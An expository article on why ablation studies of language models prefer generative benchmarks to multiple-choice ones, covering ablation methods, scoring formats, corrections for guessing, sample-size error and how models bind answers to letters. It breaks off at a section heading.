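# Why ablation studies of language models prefer generative benchmarks to multiple-choice ones

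## How ablation studies score a language model

An ablation study disables part of a trained language model and measures what the model can no longer do. Researchers run these studies to learn which parts of a model an ability depends on, such as arithmetic or recalling facts. Engineers run them to find parts they can delete to make a model cheaper to run. Both compare the model's scores on a test before and after disabling the part, so their conclusions depend on the test.

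Most of the tests in use are classification benchmarks, usually multiple-choice, which score a model by which of a few listed answers it ranks highest. A generative benchmark has the model write an answer and grades it. Some ablation studies use only generative benchmarks, and there is an argument that this is the better practice. Understanding that argument takes some knowledge of what happens inside a model when a part is removed, and of how a program scores a model's output.

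### What an ablation removes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A single run also yields the model's prediction at every earlier position in the text, and much of the scoring described below uses these predictions. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains, a researcher can give the model a finished answer and read off the probability of each token in it from one run.

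Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each position in the text has a vector (a long list of numbers), which passes up through the layers. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. First, the attention part, made up of parallel units called attention heads, brings in information from earlier positions. For example, a head might carry information about the word "France" to the position where the model has to name a capital. Then the feed-forward part, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and this addition is called the residual connection. If *x* enters the layer, *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the MLP, the layer passes on *x* + *a* + *m*.

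A model can still work after losing a whole layer because each layer adds its attention output *a* and MLP output *m* to its input *x*. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set every weight matrix (the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and the three matrices of the MLP) and every bias in one layer to zero. Multiplying by a zero matrix gives zero, so *a* and *m* become zero and the layer passes *x* unchanged to the next layer. (The paper's formula has a normalisation step around *x*, but in Llama and Qwen, the two model families it studies, that step applies only to the inputs of attention and the MLP, so *x* itself is not altered.) Without the residual connection, a zeroed layer would output only zeros, and later layers would receive no information about the prompt.

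Zero ablation, the simplest variant, sets a part's output to zero, which may be a value the part never produces in normal use. Suppose an MLP adds roughly the same large vector to every text, and later layers have adapted to it. Zeroing the MLP removes this constant along with whatever the MLP computes about the particular question, and the later layers may fail merely because their input is unusual. Mean ablation instead replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference texts, which keeps the constant and removes only what varied from text to text. A drop in score under mean ablation is therefore somewhat better evidence that the part did something specific to the question, though the result now depends on which reference texts the researcher chose.

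The ablated part can be smaller than a layer. Nepal and colleagues also disabled attention and the MLP separately, and found that at layer 18 of Llama the MLP accounted for nearly all of the damage, while disabling attention did little. Other researchers ablate single attention heads or neurons.

### From a lower score to a claim about a part

The usual measure of damage is the accuracy drop, the score before ablation minus the score after it. A model that goes from 80% to 20% has dropped 60 points. Its retention, the later score divided by the earlier one, is 25%. Retention makes it easier to compare models that started at different levels, but it does not show the starting level. In some papers, it is unclear whether a "60% drop" means 60 percentage points or 60% of the original score.

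Nepal and colleagues graded each ablated model on 1,000 problems from one maths benchmark and 1,000 trivia questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.6 points, so a difference of a point or two between layers could be due to chance.

To infer from a large drop in score that a named ability depends on the disabled part of the model (a localisation claim), a researcher must make at least two assumptions. The first is that the model lost that ability and not something else the test requires, such as understanding the format of the question. The second is that the damage was selective. Nepal and colleagues found that disabling layer 1 of Qwen, or either of the first two layers of Llama, left models that could not produce coherent text at all. Maths scores collapse in such a model, but so does everything else, so the drop does not show that the layer is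 specific to maths.

To guard against this, researchers add a specificity control, a second test of a different ability. In the same study, removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, cut maths accuracy by 60 to 80%, while the largest falls on trivia were between 10 and 30%. The written answers also help show how a model fails. One question asked how many hours a girl needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The intact Qwen model found a rate of 0.4 pages a minute, divided 120 by 0.4 to get 300 minutes, and answered 5 hours. Without layer 23, it set out the same plan in fluent English and found the same rate, but it divided 120 by 0.4 to get 2,400, then wrongly converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours. One transcript proves little, but this one shows the kind of failure that a researcher hopes to find behind a drop in maths accuracy, where the model can no longer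 do the arithmetic but still writes fluently.

If removing a part leaves the score unchanged, that also doesn't prove the part is irrelevant. Another part may have compensated for it, or the test may be too insensitive to detect the loss. A test's sensitivity depends partly on how it turns the model's output into a score.

### One question, three scores

The LM Evaluation Harness is a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, whose developers include Biderman and colleagues. *Prompt Formats*, part of its documentation, lays out the question "What is the capital of France?" in several ways, with Berlin, Madrid, Paris and London as the options.

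In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The program runs the model once and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. If the correct option is Paris, labelled C, the model is marked correct when C is the most probable of the four. To succeed, the model has to recognise Paris as the right option, keep track of its label, and raise the probability of that label. It doesn't have to produce the word "Paris", or even be likely to answer with a letter. A model that gives 2% to C, 1% to each of the other letters and 95% to tokens that make no sense here still earns full marks.

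*Answer-text scoring.* Here the prompt holds the question and "Answer:" but no options. The program appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds it, adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token *i* | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The model processes each option separately, and the scoring program then picks the one with the highest total log-probability. If the correct answer is "Paris", the model has to assign it a higher total than each of the three other options. The program also supplies the earlier tokens of each option, a practice called teacher forcing, so the model can't make a mistake partway through an answer that affects the rest of it.

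Raw totals favour short options because every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. For example, an option made of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.25, so it loses to a single-token option with probability 0.3. If the log-probabilities are divided by the number of tokens, the longer option scores higher, at −0.69 against −1.20. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compare four treatments: no correction, division by tokens, division by characters, and subtraction of the log-probability the option would have after "Answer:" alone, without the question. No single treatment did best on every benchmark, so they fix one for each. They also point out that no correction lets answer-text scoring handle an option like "none of the above", which only has meaning alongside the other options.

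In *free generation with answer extraction*, the model gets only the question and writes until it emits a stop sequence or reaches a length limit. A second program then extracts the answer from the text and compares it with the reference. To answer "Paris", the model has to rank it above everything else in its vocabulary, put it in a form that the grader recognises, and stop in time. If the answer takes several steps, each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so an early error can make later steps wrong.

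The extraction step can also fail. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, nobody can tell how much a score reflects correct answers and how much it reflects following the format. An early version of one maths task in the harness treated a colon as a stop sequence, which could cut off a reply before the answer. The maintainers of Hugging Face's public model leaderboard had used that version for thousands of models. They acknowledged the design and noted that it had since been changed in the harness.

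These methods have several names. Gu and colleagues call letter scoring the "multiple-choice formulation" and answer-text scoring the "completion" or "cloze formulation". *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two on 22 models, calls them "symbol-based" and "cloze-style". The harness also has a mixed format called "generate", in which the model writes its reply. The prompt still lists the options and the reply has to end in a letter, so the model has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. In the argument below, a generative benchmark differs from a classification benchmark in that the model has no list to choose from.

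### The benchmarks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems with 1,319 in its test portion. The sample problem on the *GSM8K* page of Inspect Evals, a test suite from the UK government, is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns 9 × $2, or $18, a day. Every GSM8K answer is a number. Models normally write out their working first, but the grader checks only the final number against the reference, so lucky guesses are rare and a sound method with one slip rarely gets credit.

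The answers to TriviaQA questions are names and facts. Its Hugging Face description lists 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, and more than 650,000 combinations of question, answer and supporting document. Ablation studies tend to leave the documents out, so that the model has to answer from memory. Each reference answer comes with a list of aliases, since people and places can have several names. Epoch AI's *TriviaQA* page lists exact match and F1, a measure of word overlap, as the typical metrics. Nepal and colleagues were more lenient and accepted any reply that contained one of the aliases.

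The classification benchmarks that most often appear beside these two are MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene), ARC (grade-school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The harness does not score all four the same way, even though they nominally share a format.

| Benchmark | Listed options | Questions | Default scoring in the harness |
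|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 1,319 (test) | free generation, exact match on the final number |
| TriviaQA | none | 17,944 (validation) | free generation, match against the aliases |
| MMLU | 4 | 14,042 (test) | letter scoring |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 10,042 (validation) | answer-text scoring |
| ARC-Challenge | 4, with a few exceptions | 1,172 (test) | answer-text scoring |
| BoolQ | 2 | 3,270 (validation) | answer-text scoring of "yes" and "no" |

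The configuration files that Biderman and colleagues print show the difference for MMLU and ARC. Both files label the task as multiple choice, but the MMLU file lists the letters A to D as the strings to score, and the ARC file lists the texts of the answers. The tutorial *HellaSwag and Multiple-Choice LLM Evals* describes the same procedure for HellaSwag as for ARC, with a correction for length. BoolQ is a borderline case because the scored strings are the answers themselves but are almost as short as letters. The example in the LM Evaluation Harness guide *Your First Task* compares the words "no" and "yes" after the passage and question.

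Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name what an ablated model had to do to pass, because default formats differ between evaluation programs and change over time. Before version 0.4.0, the harness ran MMLU in a hybrid form that displayed the lettered options and then scored the text of each option. Inspect Evals' *ARC* task has the model write out a line with the letter of its choice. Trivia can also be tested without generation. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) introduces a quiz benchmark with four options per question and scores it by likelihood, partly to avoid grading free-form replies.

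The difference is large even for undamaged models. When Biderman and colleagues ran ARC-Challenge both ways, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with answer-text scoring and 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, which is about chance. The science questions were the same, and Falcon plainly knew some of the answers but could not give them as letters.

Classification benchmarks are popular partly because they take less computation. Letter scoring needs one run of the model per question, while a written solution needs a run for each token, and Nepal and colleagues allowed up to 8,000 tokens. Testing every layer of one model on one benchmark took them between 4 and 11 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

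### The argument for generation

The case for preferring generative benchmarks in ablation studies comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Guessing hides losses. A model that has lost an ability completely still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the measured fall understates the real one.
2. Choosing an option is not the same ability as producing the answer. A test that lists options draws on skills of its own, such as matching an answer to its label, and an ablation can damage or spare those skills independently of the knowledge under study.
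3. The ability of interest is exercised in generation. People who ask whether a model can do maths or recall facts want to know whether it can work out the sum or come up with the name.

Therefore, ablation results from generative tests support stronger conclusions about which parts of a model an ability depends on.

Researchers rarely set the argument out in full. Nepal and colleagues use generative tests for both maths and trivia without stating a reason. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, come closer to stating the second and third premises. They study models with layers removed, and they distinguish benchmarks that compare the likelihoods of fixed candidates from those that require the model to generate a sequence of tokens, often over several steps of reasoning. They write that the latter place "substantially different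 demands on the model". It is hard to dispute that the demands differ, but the further claim that generation is the better guide to where an ability resides needs evidence from ablations.

The conclusion does not depend equally on all the premises. The first concerns the size of the signal. If that were the only problem, a researcher could keep multiple choice and correct for chance, or replace right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score such as the gap in probability between the right option and the wrong ones. The second is more serious for a localisation claim, because a lower multiple-choice score can lead a researcher to the wrong part of the model. An ablation that destroys the matching of answers to labels would look like a loss of knowledge. The third matters most when the answer takes several steps. A model that writes out its working on a GSM8K problem can write down intermediate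 results and use them later, whereas letter scoring would require it to finish the calculation before its first token. The contrast is much weaker for a one-word trivia answer.

Later sections examine each premise, along with a difficulty that the argument leaves out. Biderman and colleagues recommend likelihood scoring for small or weak models because it can detect some understanding in a model that cannot write well. Gu and colleagues similarly note that generative tasks tend to give less useful signals early in training. Ablation also weakens a model. If it has ruined the model's ability to write, a generative test may show a total loss of knowledge that the model still has.

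## How guessing shrinks a measured loss

The first premise of the argument for generative benchmarks is that guessing hides losses. How much it hides depends on the number of answer options and can be calculated with simple algebra.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *a* of the questions and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and one in *k* of the others, so on average

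accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*

A model that knows nothing (*a* = 0) scores 1/*k*, which is the chance floor of the test. If an ablation lowers the known share from *a*₀ to *a*₁, accuracy falls by

(*a*₀ − *a*₁)(1 − 1/*k*)

When a model forgets the answer to a question with *k* options, it can still guess correctly 1/*k* of the time, so it loses only 1 − 1/*k* of a mark on average. A four-option test therefore shows three quarters of the true loss, and a two-option test shows half. When a model has to write a name or a number, it will almost never guess the right one, so the test shows nearly the whole loss.

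The table works through a model that knows 60% of the answers before an ablation and either 30% or none of them afterwards.

| Test | Before | After, 30% known | Retention | After, nothing known | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Four options | 70 | 47.5 | 68% | 25 | 36% |
| Two options | 80 | 65 | 81% | 50 | 63% |

Guessing distorts retention more than the plain drop, because the floor raises both scores in the ratio. The distortion also depends on the model's starting score. Suppose two models lose every answer they knew on a four-option test. The one that knew 90% of the answers falls from 92.5% to 25%, a retention of 27%, while the one that knew 20% falls from 40% to 25%, a retention of 63%. On a classification benchmark, retention is therefore a poor way to compare models that start at different levels.

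Guessing can also make an ablation look more selective than it is, if the target ability has a generative test and the specificity control is multiple-choice. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied two small hybrid models, which combine attention with a mechanism that carries information along the text using less computation. When they switched off attention in the middle third of the layers of one model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, its GSM8K score fell from 40% to zero, while its MMLU score fell only from 56.8% to 44.1%. They suggest that attention in these layers is specifically critical for mathematical reasoning. The model kept 78% of its raw MMLU score, but only 60% of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 31.8 points to 19.1. The ablation still reduced maths performance more than MMLU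 performance, but the difference is smaller after accounting for guessing.

### A broken model that still scores

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They were looking for attention heads that serve one ability, such as maths, and also found a few "universal" heads whose removal damages almost everything. One of these is head 29 of layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B (L1H29, counting both from zero). Setting the output of this one head, out of the model's 1,024, to zero had the following effect.

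| Benchmark | Intact | Without L1H29 | Retention | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 1.2 | 2% | near 0 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 23.2 | 34% | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.2 | 22.8 | 41% | about 25 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 30.0 | 38% | 25 |
| BoolQ | 84.1 | 58.9 | 70% | 50, or 62 for always "yes" |

The model could no longer write properly. On GSM8K, it often repeated one sentence of its working. On MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, it kept returning the same function to test whether a number is prime, whatever the task. On the classification benchmarks, it gave every option an extremely low likelihood but still scored points, because one option always ranks highest. Bair and colleagues measure general ability by the average of the four classification benchmarks, and on that measure this model kept 47% of its score.

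BoolQ has the highest retention, at 70%, but the ablated model's score of 58.9% is about three points lower than a program would get by always answering "yes". *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected its questions from real Google searches, and "yes" is the right answer to 62.17% of those in the validation set. The score for always giving the most common answer is called the majority-class floor. It is the right comparison here because the two answers are not equally common. Comparing the model with a coin flip, which would score 50%, makes it seem to retain some ability to read a passage and answer a question about it.

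A model could score 58.9% on BoolQ without reading anything. If it answers "yes" to a share *q* of the questions, regardless of their content, its expected accuracy is 0.622*q* + 0.378(1 − *q*), which is 58.9% when *q* is about 87%. Counting the ablated model's answers would be an easy way to check whether it behaved like this. Ablating a neighbouring head, L1H31, left accuracy at 1.3% on GSM8K and 61.8% on BoolQ, almost exactly the majority-class floor of 62.2%.

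The floor can be higher still for a model that has had some training on the task. Clark and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, on only the questions or only the passages in BoolQ. It reached 64.5% with the questions and 66.7% with the passages, so the style of a passage partly predicts the answer. A model that has never trained on BoolQ may not pick up such cues, but a researcher who fine-tunes a model after ablating it should compare the result with these figures rather than with 50%.

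### Correcting for guessing

If the model of guessing above is right, the known share can be recovered from accuracy *p* by running the formula backwards:

*a* = (*p* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

With four options, 47.5% becomes (47.5 − 25)/75, or 30%, as it should. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies this correction question by question because the number of options varies. Exam boards have long given one mark for a right answer and taken away 1/(*k* − 1) for a wrong one. This is equivalent, since the average mark, *p* − (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1), simplifies to the formula above. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, uses this version for language models. For a test like BoolQ, where one answer is correct more often than the other, the majority-class floor can replace 1/*k*.

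The correction works well for the model without L1H29, where the classification benchmarks now show an almost total loss of performance, as GSM8K does. HellaSwag falls from 72% before the ablation to 7% after it, and MMLU, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ (using the floor of 62.2%) all end slightly below zero.

Correcting for guessing can also change which abilities seem robust. Borobia and colleagues found that TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was the benchmark least affected by their ablations, with most drops below six points. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that random guessing scores 22.6% on the version with one correct option per question, and the hybrid models' scores suggest that Borobia and colleagues used this version. The intact Falcon scored 22.3%, which is no better than guessing, so it had no above-chance performance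 to lose. The intact Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 28.5%, and removing its linear-attention layers brought it down to 23.0%, a loss of 5.5 of its 5.9 points above chance.

However, the formula only holds if a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all the options. Suppose an ablated model can rule out two of the four options on every question and guesses between the other two. It scores 50%, which the correction turns into a known share of 33%, although the model may be unable to answer any of the questions without seeing the options. Even after the correction, such partial knowledge makes a loss look smaller than it would on a generative test.

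Guesses are often not random either. Without L1H29, Llama scored 23.2% on MMLU, which is 1.8 points below chance. With 14,042 questions, that gap is about five standard errors, too large to be random variation. One possible cause is a preference for a single letter. A model that always answers A scores slightly under 25% if A is correct slightly less than a quarter of the time. The correction then gives a slightly negative known share, which is impossible for an amount of knowledge. A more serious problem is that such a model scores about 25% whether it has lost its knowledge of the subject or only its ability to answer by letter. In the smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found heads whose removal lowered MMLU scores to chance but barely changed scores on most other tests, and no adjustment for guessing could show which of these two losses caused the drop.

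### What correction leaves unexplained

If guessing were the only difference between the two kinds of test, damaging a model should lower its generative and corrected multiple-choice scores by the same proportion. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this with the same questions in both formats. They removed half of Qwen3-8B's weights with WANDA, a compression method that deletes the individual weights it rates as least important. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, and there were 200 questions in each of nine languages.

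To allow for guessing, they divided each drop in accuracy by the format's original accuracy above the guessing floor. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points above the floor, or about 0.05. The figure was 0.10 when the prompt listed the options but the model still had to write its answer, and 0.21 for free generation. Even after this adjustment, free generation showed about four times as much damage as multiple choice.

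Easy wrong options do not seem to explain the gap. The wrong options were answers to other questions in the same language, so a model might dismiss them because they do not fit the passage. Wen and colleagues replaced them with the answers spelled most like the correct one, and accuracy still fell only from 85.0% to 82.1%.

Partial knowledge is a better explanation. For questions that the compressed model still got right as multiple choice but could no longer answer in writing, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. That is high enough to beat three wrong options, but a model that always writes its top prediction will write something else.

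Correcting for guessing removes the marks that a model earns by luck, but it can't turn a multiple-choice score into the score that the model would get by writing. The remaining gap varies, so researchers can't simply apply a second correction. In Qwen models smaller than 8B, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as generation accuracy, even on the adjusted scale. WANDA removes weights throughout the model, and an ablation that targets one head or layer may affect the two formats differently.

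### Small samples can hide more than guessing does

Guessing shrinks a loss by a known factor, while a small sample can make it impossible to tell whether there was a loss at all. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

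Generation is slow, so researchers tend to use fewer questions for it. Borobia and colleagues used 2,000 questions from MMLU. For GSM8K they used 100 in their main ablations and 50 when they ablated one third of the layers at a time, because of limited computing power.

With those sample sizes, if the share of questions a model knows falls from 60% to 50%, the expected drop on 100 generative questions is 10 points, with a standard error of 7.0 points. A drop of 1.4 standard errors could easily be noise. On 2,000 four-option questions, guessing shrinks the expected drop to 7.5 points, from 70% to 62.5%, but the standard error is only 1.5 points. That drop is five standard errors, which is hard to mistake for chance. The multiple-choice test is therefore more likely to detect the loss, even though it understates its size.

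With the same number of questions, a generative benchmark would detect this loss more reliably than a multiple-choice one. To detect it equally well, a researcher would need about 1.6 times as many four-option questions, or 2.8 times as many two-option ones. But Borobia and colleagues had 20 to 40 times as many MMLU questions as generative ones. Letter scoring takes much less compute per question, so researchers can usually run the extra questions.

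When two models answer the same questions, as they do before and after an ablation, Miller recommends computing the difference for each question and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others, which makes a small sample more informative. In the example, if the ablation makes the model forget the answers to 10 of the 100 generative questions and changes nothing else, the standard error falls from 7.0 to 3.0 points, and the 10-point drop becomes 3.3 standard errors.

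Multiple choice gains less from pairing, because an ablated model may guess differently from the intact model on questions that neither can answer. If it guesses afresh on all of these, a four-option test needs about 4.3 times as many questions as a generative one to be equally sensitive, which is still far below the ratio of 20 to 1. Generative results can also change at random. Nepal and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so even an intact model can gain or lose questions between two runs. Miller's remedy is to ask each question several times and average the results, which multiplies the computation again.

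When a model gets every question wrong, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulations with known true scores to show that the usual 95% intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near zero. For no right answers out of 100, it runs from 0 to 3.7%, and for none out of 50, from 0 to 7.1%.

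This matters for the finding about Falcon's middle layers. Switching off attention in those layers cut the GSM8K score from 40% to zero, which is a clear drop even with 50 questions. But when Borobia and colleagues switched off attention in the early third of the layers, the model got only 4% right, or two out of 50. The Wilson interval for that score runs from about 1% to 13% and overlaps heavily with the interval for zero, so the maths score alone can't show that the middle layers matter more than the early ones. The argument for the middle layers depends on MMLU, which fell to 27.8% without early attention but only to 44.1% without middle attention.

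Noise also exaggerates the largest drop when a researcher tests many parts and picks the one whose removal lowers the score most. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem when a researcher tries many prompts and reports the best score. With fewer than several hundred examples, the best of even a few random guessers can beat the usual chance level by at least 10%. In an ablation study, suppose a model has 32 layers and removing any one of them leaves its true score at 60%. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 32 scores on 100 questions will be about 10 points below the true score. With 2,000 four-option questions and a true score of 70%, the gap would be only about two points. In practice, the effect is probably smaller because each ablated model answers the same questions, so the errors are partly shared. Testing the chosen part again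 on fresh questions removes the bias from picking the lowest score.

### The floor depends on the possible answers

A benchmark's floor depends on how many answers could pass as correct and how likely a damaged model is to hit one, not on generation itself. TriviaQA has a floor near zero because the model has to write a name. The quiz benchmark that Mosolova and Seddah introduced tests the same kind of knowledge but lists four options, so its floor is 25%. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms* uses a story test in which the model chooses between two endings, so the floor is 50%.

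A test can have a floor near zero even if the model generates no text. The L1H29 experiment included Arithmetic, a benchmark of short sums. The LM Evaluation Harness scores it by likelihood, like the multiple-choice benchmarks, but each question has only one reference answer. The model passes if each token of that answer is its most probable next token out of the whole vocabulary, whereas a multiple-choice answer only has to be more likely than three alternatives. Without L1H29, the model's score fell from 85.3% to 0.0%.

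Asking a multiple-choice question repeatedly can also lower the score a model gets by guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) proposes giving credit only for consistent correct answers. A model that guesses at random among five options has about one chance in ten million of being right all ten times. The repetitions have to vary the options, since a model scored by likelihood gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Reordering also exposes a model that always chooses A.

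Conversely, lenient grading can raise the floor of a generative test. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, corrects its scores for chance and checks the result with a simple program that isn't a language model. The program should score about zero, but it scored 6.2% at one level of difficulty because one type of question accepted too wide a range of answers.

Bair and colleagues' test of swearing may have a similar weakness. It counts the swear words a model produces, relative to the intact model. Without L1H29, the score fell by only 0.25 points out of 100, even though the model could hardly solve a maths problem or write a program. Listing swear words may not need this head, but a model could also score well on this test by repeating itself.

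The trivia results of Nepal and colleagues raise the same concern, because a reply of up to 8,000 tokens counted as correct if it contained a correct alias anywhere. They also told some of the Llama models to think step by step about trivia questions, which encourages longer replies. A damaged model that lists many names is more likely to include the right one by chance. Wen and colleagues also searched for the correct answer within the reply, but they cut replies off at 32 tokens, which makes a lucky match much less likely. A researcher could measure the floor directly by grading each reply against the aliases of a different question. If 5% of the replies pass, the model would score about 5% without knowing any of the answers.

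## What choosing among options tests besides the ability

Multiple-choice scores still differ from written ones after a correction for guessing, because choosing an option is a different task from writing an answer. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. A model that knows the answer can write "Canberra" without seeing any options. A model that only recognises the answer may rank Canberra above Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, yet write "Sydney" when it has no options to compare. If the test asks for a letter, the model must also match Canberra to option C and output "C". Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) call this last step symbol binding in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, using a term from earlier work by Robinson and Wingate.

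Scoring a model on the text of its answer tests only whether it recognizes the right answer. Scoring it on the letter it picks also tests binding, which is the ability to match an answer to its letter. An ablation that breaks binding can therefore look like a loss of knowledge, as has happened in Llama models. Other ablations of Llama models have left the letter score unchanged even though the model failed at almost everything.

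### From an option to its letter

Intact models can also fail to bind an answer to its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU by letter and by answer text. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% by letter, about chance, and 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% and 65%. They also gave the models a synthetic test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given token. Only the largest model beat chance. The 7-billion-parameter model evidently had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but could not attach a letter to it.

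They went on to trace how the 70-billion model produces the letter. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and copies the most information from the positions that match best. In Chinchilla, the process seems to run as follows:

1. At the last position of the prompt, heads called content gatherers attend to the text of the correct option and bring information about it forward. The most prominent is head 18 of layer 24.
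2. "Correct letter" heads turn this information into a query that matches the label of the correct option, such as the C in "(C)".
3. The same heads copy that letter and raise its probability as the next token.

Lieberum and colleagues tested the later steps with activation patching, which copies internal values from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Of more than 5,000 attention heads and MLPs, they picked the 45 whose outputs directly favored the correct letter most. When they copied in those outputs from a prompt with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. The evidence for the first step is more preliminary.

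The mechanism also depends partly on the letters A to D, which have nothing to do with how much sociology or biology the model knows. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without any loss on ordinary prompts. When the labels were random capitals, patching in this reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the labels were 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly on the whole task.

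Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar division of labour in open models. To separate binding an answer to its letter from knowing the answer, they wrote a test called Colors, with questions like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and four colours as options. Every model they tried could write the colour 100% of the time, but some failed when they had to answer with a letter, so those failures had to come from the format.

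In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, patching the output of layer 24 at the last position was enough to change the letter the model chose, and a single attention head accounted for the effect. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the same layer mattered for Colors and for HellaSwag, which they ran with lettered options. In later layers, MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally, while a few attention heads separated the correct letter from the rest. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave higher scores to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29 of 32.

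The base version of Olmo 7B learned to choose the right letter on Colors between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, going from near chance to nearly 100%, though it still did poorly on harder datasets. A letter-scored benchmark run on an earlier checkpoint would have been a poor measure of what the model had learned.

### Heads that recognise an answer the model gets wrong

Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found attention heads that pick the right option more often than the model outputs the right letter. They call these select-and-copy heads. For each head, they compared the query at the last position with the key at the end of each option's line, and took the best match as the head's answer. They used 5% of the questions to choose the best head and tested it on the rest.

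On HellaSwag, Llama-3-8B gave the correct letter 33.5% of the time, while its best attention head picked the correct option 60.9% of the time. Each question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", that were never correct. On MMLU the head's advantage was under one point, and in the 70-billion version the head was slightly less accurate than the letters the model chose. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that their method measures how well an option fits the question, which helps less when the question needs outside knowledge. So the HellaSwag result is good evidence that the model can recognize the right ending, but it doesn't show that the model could have written it.

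They also zeroed the ten best heads in two models. Accuracy fell on most of the datasets, sometimes below chance. Because all the datasets were multiple-choice, the drop can't show whether the heads handle the subject matter or only the selection of an answer option.

More recent work suggests that models choose an option before they choose its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A probe could identify the list position of the model's choice right after the last option, but could identify the letter only near the point of output. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels but kept the option texts in order, the early signal followed the position and the late signal followed the letter. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark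 for interpretability methods, supports the same order with interventions that separate an option's position from its letter.

However, a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. When Wong and colleagues patched the signal right after the last option, the answer hardly changed, but it did change when they patched the signal at the final token before the letter.

Researchers also disagree about what the relevant heads respond to. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend to the content of an option, so they resemble content gatherers more than correct letter heads. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, examines prompts that put the options before the question. The model can't mark an option as correct while reading it if it hasn't seen the question, so such a mark can't be the whole mechanism. *Unexplored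 flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that, in a model that also takes images, the attention of certain "copy" heads varies with the set of labels in the prompt. The details probably differ between models and prompts, but in each case some of the components that produce a letter answer serve the multiple-choice format.

### Two misleading ablations

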